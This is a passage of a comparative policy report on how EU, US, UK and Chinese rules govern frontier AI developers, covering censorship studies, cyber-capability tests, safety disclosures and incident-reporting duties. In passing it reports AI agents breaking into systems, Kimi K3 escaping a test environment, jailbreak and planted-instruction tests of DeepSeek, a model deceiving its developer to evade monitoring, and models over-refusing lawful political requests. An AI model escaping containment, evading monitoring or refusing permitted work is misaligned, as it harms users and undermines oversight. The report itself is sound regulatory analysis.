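The incidents also came before some of the newer laws were fully in force. The Commission gained its powers over models three days after Anthropic's disclosure, and the frontier laws in New York and Illinois do not take effect until January 2027. If an identical break-in happened a year later, different American rules would apply and the AI Office would have more experience. The gap in the rules for testing would remain, however, because Chinese filing rules and probably the EU's Act exempt that stage, and British law has no rule for it.

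Where a developer is based also matters. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so the FTC could compel them directly, while British officials could only ask for cooperation and Chinese regulators had little reason to write to them. If an agent from a Hangzhou developer had broken into a bank in Frankfurt, the CAC could have summoned the company's executives within days, but the European Commission would have had to enforce its demands against a company with perhaps no office in Europe.

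The known incidents are also a biased sample. Anthropic appears in the record partly because it searched 140,000 test runs and published what it found. A developer that never checked its logs would appear to have had no incidents. Judging regulatory systems by the number of disclosed incidents would therefore penalise those in which companies look hardest. The lack of a comparable disclosure by a Chinese developer could mean better containment, fewer agents under test, weaker monitoring or a private report to the authorities, and outsiders could not tell which.

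## What tests of models and company documents show

If a government's rules change what developers do, some sign of it should appear in their models or published documents. Researchers have found clear signs of China's political goals in Chinese models. Signs that any country's rules affect how well a model resists misuse are harder to find, and much of the evidence on misuse comes from American and British officials testing Chinese products.

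### The same petition in Beijing and Washington

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests from an invented citizen who wants help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some requests ask for help expressing an opinion and others for help organising people. Each has three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, which differ only in the city names and the word for the government. The researchers sent them all in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

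| Type of request | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented country | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Help with organising people, all settings | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Help with expressing an opinion, all settings | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi, for example, planned a petition for a Canadian city but referred the user to official channels when the request concerned Chinese cities. General caution cannot explain the difference, because a cautious model would refuse both requests. The Chinese models also refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, which fits the concern with "social mobilisation capabilities" in China's filing rules.

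The four models refused 42 percent of requests that only criticised a government, although earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often left criticism alone and removed calls to action. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests, three of the four could tell criticism from organising about 95 percent of the time, so an inability to tell them apart does not explain the refusals. A developer may find it safer to refuse too much. China's review standard caps refusals of legitimate questions, but the developer writes the test that checks for them.

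The comparison between countries is weaker than the comparison within each model. Liu and colleagues also found that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for equally harmful non-political ones. But about 17 of the 70 possible ways to split the eight models into two groups of four give a gap at least as large. The gap disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini.

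### Omissions, and the language of the question

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured false answers as well as refusals. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages blocked in China, and events that the government had censored on social media.

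When the questions were in Chinese, refusal rates for the Chinese models ranged from 10 percent for ChatGLM to 60 percent for BaiChuan, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8 percent of the questions. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models, although BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap in refusal rates was much smaller on 30 less sensitive subjects. Most of the models are from 2023, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

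Chinese models do not necessarily refuse more often than others on ordinary subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of Wikipedia material in English, compared with 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals included material on freedom of speech in China.

Censorship can also make a model look safe by lowering its rate of compliance with requests. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with information operations, uses 50 factually grounded claims critical of China to separate censorship from safety. Ten of the 19 models treated these claims much like other political claims, and Claude Opus 5 helped with them more often than with harmless ones. Censorship explained part of the low scores of models from two Chinese laboratories.

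Results also depend on the language of the question. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that it agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7 percent in English. Liu and colleagues counted refusals and found the opposite pattern for requests set in China. The gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign settings fell by about 42 points when they repeated their experiment in Chinese, partly because the models more often gave evasive answers instead of refusing. Evasive answers made up 23 percent of political replies in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals, or testing only in English, would therefore miss some of the censorship.

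### In the weights or in the service

A developer can train restrictions into a model's weights, so that copies of the model include them, or put filters around the model on its own servers. The CAC's filing review covers the public service, so filters on the developer's servers might be enough to pass.

Chinese developers use both filters and training to control how their models handle political subjects. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters in DeepSeek's official app interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive subjects, and the weights of its R1 model also contain learned political behaviour. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that R1's written reasoning often mentioned sensitive terms that its final answer left out. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3 Max sometimes returned a server error to questions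 about Taiwan, which suggests that a filter had stopped the questions before they reached the model.

The clearest case is Alibaba's QwQ-32B. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that the model showed minimal censorship when the researchers ran it on their own machines and much more on the company's website. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the service. Liu and colleagues could not separate the model's censorship from the service's, because they counted blocks by a company's platform as refusals.

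Restrictions in the weights can be changed or lost. Independent groups have changed R1's political behaviour without retraining it from scratch. Developers can also train a new model on an older one's answers, which is called distillation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* notes that R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it, but the San Francisco company CTGT found that this does not always happen. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a CTGT model that acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, although the DeepSeek model it had learned from denied the evidence. The result may depend on which answers the new model learns from. CTGT also has a commercial interest in the question because it sells customised models.

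### Chinese influence on Western models

China's information controls also affect models that no Chinese official supervises. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models answered more favourably about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026), which probably describes the same research, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The controls probably affect these models through training data, because state media fill part of the Chinese-language internet and developers everywhere collect text from it.

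*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of this bias in every model it evaluated. The American models refused 22.9 percent of requests set in China, which is consistent with that finding but could also come from caution about users who might face arrest. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-written summary of other research, says that major American models often decline to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticise elected ones. Comparing Chinese and Western models may therefore understate the effect of Chinese censorship, since some of it has reached both groups.

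### Hacking ability and weak safeguards

Chinese chatbots may be safer than American ones for everyday users. Mint's *China is worried AI threatens party rule* reports that, according to researchers outside China, Chinese chatbots produce less violence and pornography and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. Chinese officials have long policed these subjects online. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in the same article that recent tests found Chinese chatbots easier than American ones to jailbreak in English.

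AISI and CAISI have measured hacking ability most thoroughly. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the first test, ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In the second, it must break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The average ExploitBench score for American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

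| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so success there does not mean the model could break into a well-protected company.

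The testers switched off system-level safeguards that the public versions of the closed American models have. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The test is therefore a fair comparison of the models' abilities but not of their safeguards.

The agencies published these results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline to release the weights. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of an AISI test environment but did not try to enter other companies' websites.

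Chinese open-weight models are close behind the American frontier on cyber tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and on a simulated network it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI met few refusals, and when DeepSeek's model refused, the testers asked again.

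In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, based on nine benchmarks in five fields. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index shows a steady gap while CAISI shows a widening one. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which limits how much it could favour American models. But when it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, the commerce secretary declared that "American AI dominates".

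In that 2025 evaluation, CAISI used a common jailbreak to get DeepSeek's most secure model to answer 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the companies' services. That cannot be true of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI may therefore have compared a Chinese model running without external safeguards with American models that still had some.

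China publishes little that could balance this record. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's self-described counterpart to AISI, was not set up to test frontier models. AISI's earlier tests showed that American safeguards are not secure in absolute terms.

### Nine results at launch out of 857 releases

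In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm examined 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published result to 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine, or 1.1 percent, had a published result by the day of release.

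The figure of nine out of 857 is easy to misread because SemiAnalysis counted a release only if it found a specific result for that model, on a subject such as harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous abilities. It ignored general statements that a developer had tested a model. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the 857 include 116 research models and that SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship's result to its other sizes. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score 10 percent. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against ranking companies by their percentages.

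The study also does not show that the other models went untested, since companies may have kept their results private. Its totals leave 13 of the 857 releases unexplained. SemiAnalysis found no disclosure for 813, which together with the 31 makes 844.

Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian account of the study, reports that only four of the nine launch documents described how safely the model behaved and only three included tests of cyber or biological abilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a full assessment of dangerous abilities. Results for another 16 models came after release, with a median delay of 42 days. These numbers fit the Chinese rules, which require developers to give test results to the CAC before a public launch but do not require them to publish any.

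Developers can also move disclosures from public channels to official ones. Z.ai used to list on its website the software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, it then took the list down and said it would publish later findings through state databases. Chinese developers admit to some misbehaviour by their AI in technical papers, such as agents that crashed internal systems, but Colville found no paper that disclosed an attack on an outsider.

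SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major launches, but counting every small or experimental release would lower their percentages too. Nobody appears to have published a count of the frameworks that developers have issued under California's SB 53, or of the signatories that follow the EU's Code of Practice. The closest European figure comes from Mondaq, which reported that 30 or more companies lacked a training summary in August 2026.

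### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than the number of documents they publish. A panel of experts grades them in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and one of the six areas is "existential safety", so the grades reflect its priorities.

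Anthropic ranked first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta came fourth. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed, with xAI in seventh place and the other two below it. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud must therefore have come fifth and sixth, ahead of the American company xAI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives Anthropic 2.66 points, xAI 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47.

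These results show no clear pattern by government. Anthropic and xAI are subject to the same federal and Californian authorities, but their scores are two points apart on a four-point scale. Mistral failed, although it is based in the EU, the only one of the four jurisdictions whose law requires developers to assess systemic risks. Google DeepMind, based in London, ranks near the top although the UK has no frontier AI law.

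The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger levels. SB 53 may have encouraged this, because it makes published commitments enforceable. But a company that feared falling behind its competitors would have reason to drop its promise even without the law.

### What else could explain the differences

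The best evidence that Chinese rules affect Chinese models comes from comparisons that hold the company or the model constant. The version of QwQ-32B on the company's own website, where the filing rules apply, was stricter than the other version. Both use the same weights, so differences in money, staff or training data cannot explain the gap. In Pan and Xu's sample, ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models and was the only one of them released before the Interim Measures took effect. Foreign models changed little over the same period. But ChatGLM is one model from one company, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the difference.

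The case for regulation is much weaker for dangerous abilities and published documents, where other causes fit at least as well.

- **Resources.** A developer short of chips and specialists may spend what it has on ability. If its model trails the frontier, it may also reason that a stronger model has already created the danger.
- **Open weights.** A developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor users or screen their requests, and anyone with the file can often undo training that makes a model refuse. It therefore gains less from safeguards than a company that sells access. However, CAISI's American group in 2025 included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. If gpt-oss took part in the jailbreak test, open weights alone cannot explain why DeepSeek did so much worse.
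- **Company culture.** Z.ai and DeepSeek are subject to the same Chinese rules, yet Z.ai ranked higher in the index and published more about its latest model. Some founders and staff simply care more about safety than others.

In the United States, the major developers published safety frameworks before any state required them, which is also evidence against a legal explanation. A count of American documents in 2026 would mostly reflect practices that began before the law.

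A before-and-after test of one developer's models would be more informative. AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3 in July 2026, three months before China proposed export controls on AI that writes malicious code. After the proposal, Moonshot reduced the cyber functions of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The agencies could run ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro to measure how far its ability had fallen. A similar test of new open-weight models from developers outside China would show whether the fall was limited to companies under the Chinese proposal. No such results appear to have been public by early December.

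## Developers that answer to several national regulators

Most frontier developers are subject to several governments at once, which is partly why it is hard to trace a model's behaviour to one government's rules. OpenAI trains its models in the United States, sells them in Paris and London, and answers questions from officials in Brussels and Washington. Each government's law applies only to companies with some link to that government, but some laws require so little of a link that they can cover a developer with no office in the country.

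### What brings a foreign company under a law

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that makes a model available in the EU. Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025) notes that this can include firms with no physical presence there. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if it is available through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an app. A model that people in the EU can download is therefore on the market even if its developer has earned no revenue.

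A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it releases the model. Under Article 54 of the Act, the representative must check that the developer has drawn up its documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer the AI Office's requests. A representative that has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. The Office may therefore receive warnings from representatives, although the developer chooses and pays its own.

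China's filing rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, the CAC tells the relevant bodies to take technical measures against a service from abroad that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so officials have had little reason to apply the filing rules to them.

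New York's law covers models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no clause on territory, but a court would still want a connection between the company and California before enforcing the law. A foreign laboratory with paying customers in Los Angeles would probably have one, but the case is harder for a laboratory that only employs a remote programmer there.

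| Jurisdiction | What links a foreign company to it | Does the law reach training abroad? | Does it reach internal use abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | placing a model on the EU market | yes, through the duty to notify, if the model is meant for the EU | sometimes |
| China | offering a service to the public there | no | no |
| California | a connection that a court accepts | yes, above 10^26 operations | yes, for large developers |
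| New York | developing, deploying or operating the model partly in the state | yes, if the model also has that link | yes, on the same condition |
| US federal government | American chips or technology under export law | indirectly, through the chips | only if export controls cover the model |
| UK | no frontier law; data protection and online safety laws apply to some services with British users | no | no, unless it involves British users' personal data |

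EU rules sometimes cover a model that its developer has not released, but how far they reach is uncertain. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If an American company never releases a model but uses it to write the code of an app that Europeans buy, the model is on the EU market on a literal reading of the guidelines. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a judge might well decide that selling an app does not place the model that wrote its code on the market.

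### An incident on day 0

A hypothetical American developer in March 2027 has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, has revenue above $500 million, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. At noon on day 0, it learns that one of its agents has escaped its user's control and shut down the computers of a hospital in Lyon, and that a patient has died as a result.

The American reporting duties depend little on where an incident happens. California requires a report of any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, wherever it happens, and New York does the same if the model is also in use in the state. All three states' lists of incidents include loss of control that causes a death. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) does not limit its reporting deadlines to harm in Europe either, so a death in Chicago would seem to be reportable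 under the Code too.

| Time after noon on day 0 | Whom the developer must tell | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | a suitable authority, such as the police, under all three state laws | the agent still puts lives in imminent danger |
| 2 days | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | the shutdown was a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 72 hours | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | none beyond the incident itself |
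| 72 hours | Illinois's emergency agency and its attorney general | none beyond the incident itself |
| 5 days | AI Office | the shutdown counts only as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 10 days | AI Office | the death is the only ground for reporting |
| 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | none beyond the incident itself |
| day 30 | AI Office, with an update | the first report went in on day 2 and the incident is unresolved |
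| 60 days after the incident is resolved | AI Office, with a final report | none |

The three EU deadlines in the middle of the table are alternatives. If the hospital's computers come back the next morning, the disruption is arguably not irreversible, and the developer can use the five-day limit. A company that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline, but Article 55 still requires it to report without undue delay.

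In the initial report, California and New York require only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. The AI Office requires the chain of events, the people affected, the model's role, and what the developer plans to do or recommends that officials do. A full analysis of the cause can wait for later reports. The company therefore has the least time for its most detailed report, at least if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure.

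None of these reports replaces another. All three states can accept compliance with a suitable federal incident rule in place of their own, but the clauses allowing this do not mention foreign law, so a report to the EU would not meet California's requirement. California and Illinois can still pass reports to the federal government, among others, and New York can pass them to "other governmental entities", a phrase that might cover the AI Office.

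In the UK, whose approach Morgan Lewis calls "compliance-lite", the developer has no specific duty to tell AISI or anyone else about the agent, though it could tell AISI voluntarily. If the incident exposed personal data of people in Britain, the company responsible for the data would normally have 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner's Office, the same limit as under EU data protection law.

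The developer has no obligations to the Chinese authorities if it has no networks or services in China. If it served the Chinese public, Article 14 of the Interim Measures would require it to report illegal content it discovered, with no fixed deadline. Separate CAC rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a cybersecurity incident above a set level of severity. Those rules would probably apply if the agent had shut down a hospital in Wuhan, though the hospital, rather than the developer, might have to report it.

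### When the clock starts, and what counts

The deadlines in the Lyon example are easy to calculate because the company learns everything at once. Suppose instead that on day 0 the logs strongly suggest that the agent caused a death, and the company confirms it on day 12. The 72-hour limits in New York's law and the Illinois General Assembly's text both start when the developer knows enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so both reports are due on day 3. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. A company could argue that it did not discover the incident until day 12, which would move the deadline to day 27.

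The Code's reporting periods likewise start only once the signatory knows of an incident, so signatories must also look for them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report. A company that for a month ignored a newspaper story about an incident involving its own agent would have trouble arguing that the period had not begun.

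The larger differences are in what counts as an incident.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | no report | report in 5 days |
| A released agent breaks into a company's servers and steals files, with no injuries | no report, unless it also deceived its developer in a dangerous way or the damage passed $1 billion | report in 5 days |
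| In ordinary use, a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, which materially raises the risk of a catastrophe | report | no fixed deadline if no serious incident followed |
| A chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, and the user dies | probably no report | report in 10 days |
| A model causes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | no report | report in 15 days |
| A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations causes any of these | no duty, though California and Illinois encourage reports | same deadlines |

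The states' lists of reportable incidents are narrower because they use the scale of a catastrophe as a filter. They also exclude falls in share prices from the $1 billion damage threshold, so a scandal that cut a company's value by $10 billion would not count by itself. The EU's longer list brings in more reports, but AI Office staff have to read them, and many will have little to do with a model escaping control.

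The third row is the only case where the American laws require more. Under the EU's Code, a near miss is grounds for updating the model report, the document in which a developer justifies releasing a model. The developer must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it, but has a "reasonable" time to prepare it, so the Office might learn of the near miss weeks after New York does.

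### A Chinese model trained in Malaysia and offered in Europe

Now take an invented company in Shenzhen that plans an open-weight model with 2.2 trillion parameters and a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations. It wants to rent American chips in Malaysia for 90 days and publish the weights for anyone to download, including Europeans. If each chip sustains 0.4 × 10^15 operations a second, as in the earlier estimate for the H100, it needs

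3 × 10^25 ÷ (90 × 86,400 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 9,600 chips.

Renting in this way is an established practice. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers there.

The American rules apply first, because the company cannot train the model without chips. The November 2026 rule on rented computing applies from roughly 750 chips, and the run needs almost thirteen times that many. Whoever supplies the chips or runs the data centre must obtain the licence, so the company in Shenzhen files nothing, but it loses its run if the licence is refused. If it hides its identity behind an intermediary, it risks breaking American export law itself. The Commerce Department could also add the company to the Entity List, a blacklist, as it did with Zhipu in January 2025. None of this depends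 on the model's abilities, and at 3 × 10^25 operations the model is too small for the state laws to apply.

The company needs a Chinese filing number only if it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, not for the training run itself. Chinese data law does require official approval to send some kinds of training data abroad. Announcement 48 is also relevant because the model has more than 2 trillion parameters. Weights created on a server in Malaysia may not count as an export, because they may never cross China's border. But the training code written in Shenzhen does cross it, so the company would probably have to register an export before the run began, months before it had any weights to publish.

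The European Commission expects the company to notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed 10^25 operations, which the company knows as soon as it commits to the budget. If it already plans to release in Europe, the notice is due around day 14 of the run. The CAC's reviewers would see the model only when the company applied to launch a chatbot in China. The AI Office could learn of a Chinese model more than two months before China's main AI regulator.

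Before release, the company must also appoint its EU representative, document the model, publish a summary of the training content, and test for systemic risks. Releasing the model for free does not remove these duties, because the open-source exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of GPAI models* require the company to send its documents through EU SEND, a secure platform. Since none of the large Chinese developers has signed the Code, the company would probably have to convince the AI Office that its own methods are as good as the Code's.

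A developer also has the cheaper option of excluding the EU market. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a developer stays responsible for a model inside other companies' European products unless it explicitly excludes that market. Tencent does this in its licences for several Hunyuan models. Europeans can still find the model files, but under the Commission's guidelines a European start-up that builds such a model into a product takes over the developer's duties for a model it did not train. By contrast, a start-up that fine-tunes a model whose developer accepts responsibility becomes a developer in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, here 10^25 operations, which few start-ups could afford.

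If the company ignores all this and publishes anyway, the Commission has few good ways to enforce its rules in Shenzhen. Italy's data protection authority had the same problem in January 2025, when it asked DeepSeek about its use of personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The order did not affect the model's published weights, which remained available.

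### One policy, a late release or a second version

A developer can write one policy from the strictest parts of every law. No single law is the strictest on incidents, because the EU has the longer list of reportable events, while New York and Illinois have the shorter deadline for most of them. Under a combined policy, the developer would report any event on either list within 72 hours, or 48 hours for critical infrastructure. Lawyers may dislike this, because each unnecessary report gives an authority a reason to ask questions. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm network act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is not sure that this principle will hold in practice.

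A single policy is much easier for published documents, because the three states require nearly the same ones. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers release their models across the whole country. The law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* instead describes New York's law as one more unique state standard. Both descriptions are fair, since the laws require similar documents but set different deadlines.

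An order from one government can also change a product worldwide, whatever the company's policy, as the US Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 did in June 2026.

Some companies release late in Europe, or not at all:

- Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. Ireland's data protection regulator said the next month that Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Bard reached the EU in July, with new privacy controls.
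- Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would keep its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its licence for Llama 3.2 then withheld the rights to those models from people and companies based in the EU.
- OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU and the UK 81 days later.

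These cases show that a regulator without the power to approve releases can sometimes delay one by asking questions beforehand. They are often cited as delays caused by the AI Act, but none of them shows that. The Act's duties for models did not begin until August 2025. Bard was delayed over data protection, and Meta was then in a dispute over training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Sora also came late to the UK, which has no AI Act.

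To avoid delaying releases in the EU, the AI Office offered signatories close cooperation in the first year. A signatory acting in good faith may also release a model with an interim safety report and send the full report up to 15 business days later. This removes an excuse for launching late in Europe, but it lets people use the model before the AI Office has the full report.

A third approach is to build separate versions. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority, and returned with an age check for Italians and a form for Europeans to object to their data being used for training. ByteDance offers Doubao in China and launched a different chatbot, Cici, abroad. Developers can vary filters, forms and age checks by country cheaply because these are separate from the model. Training a second frontier model for one market would cost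 almost as much as the first, so developers have good reason to decide once how to handle dangerous abilities and change only the service for each country.

### Whether European and Californian rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls it the Brussels effect when companies adopt EU standards worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two. She argues that this happens only if a company can't easily split its product between markets. EU rules on testing frontier models and securing their weights might therefore spread, since the developer does this work once, but rules on labels, complaints and personal data probably would not.

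The evidence so far is mixed on whether the EU's Code influences developers outside the EU. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might shape global expectations, and most of the large American developers have signed it. But they were publishing safety frameworks before the Code existed, so it is hard to say how much of their testing is due to it. Meta refused to sign and continued to sell its models. Chinese developers rarely publish safety results and show little sign of following the Code at home.

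California has been copied more clearly, though by other American states. In WAND's *AI regulation*, a local news report, the Illinois bill's House sponsor says its provisions "closely mirror" those of New York and California. California's transparency reports are also public, so readers in the EU can use them. The EU's full model reports go only to the AI Office, and signatories publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

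The only American element that has reached China is the threshold of 10^26 operations, which comes from Biden's revoked 2023 order and which California later reused. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's draft export controls start at that figure, and according to ChinaTalk, the ministry said it had looked at international practice. China would use the threshold to decide which models need an export licence, but not to require safety tests.

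### When governments pull in different directions

Most of the duties in the two examples, such as sending five reports, add up without contradicting each other. A conflict arises when one government demands a document that another forbids the company to share, and the AI Office's right to demand a model's weights and source code makes this likely sooner or later. If the company in Shenzhen received such a demand, sending its code to Brussels could count as an export that needed a Chinese licence. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. The company might have to choose between a European fine and a Chinese penalty, and it would most likely fear the Chinese authorities more.

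American companies could face a similar choice. The Trump administration stopped British testers from seeing frontier models for part of 2026, and it could use export law to keep model weights from experts the Commission appoints. Developers that did not want to give access might welcome such an order, because it would give them a legal reason to refuse.

The United States has also put pressure on the EU directly. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the American mission in Brussels had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. On 25 August that year, Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December, eleven days after the Commission fined X, the US trade representative warned of fees or restrictions on European service companies and named nine, including Mistral.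 Chip restrictions would hurt most, because European developers and data centres have no comparable supplier at home.

It is difficult to show that the pressure worked. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in 2026, which Washington may have welcomed, but European companies and several member states had asked for the delay. The duties that matter most to American frontier developers stayed in place. The Commission published its Code, sent its letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, and fined Google €890 million under a different law. The public cannot see the cases that officials considered and dropped. A better test will come if the Commission opens the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that Bloomberg has reported, because any large fine would then need approval from commissioners who also want calm trade relations with Washington.

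American and Chinese officials talk less with each other about particular companies. Axios and Reuters reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November.

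## Disagreements over which system controls more

Because most frontier developers answer to several governments at once, scholars and think tanks have tried to work out which government controls them most. Their answers differ partly because some count legal duties, others look at what officials have stopped, and others ask who gets to see a model before release.

Written rules are the easiest to compare. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for scoring eight jurisdictions, including all four discussed here. It scores a government's whole set of laws, guidance and funding programmes, because looking only at the best-known law can hide strengths and gaps elsewhere. The method does not estimate whether enforcement succeeds, so a government could score well with powers it has never used.

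### Comparisons from before 2025

Older comparisons classified governments by their general approach to regulation. Anu Bradford called the American system market-driven, the European one rights-oriented and the Chinese one state-led, according to *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a University of Turku review by the doctoral researcher Xiaotong Sun.

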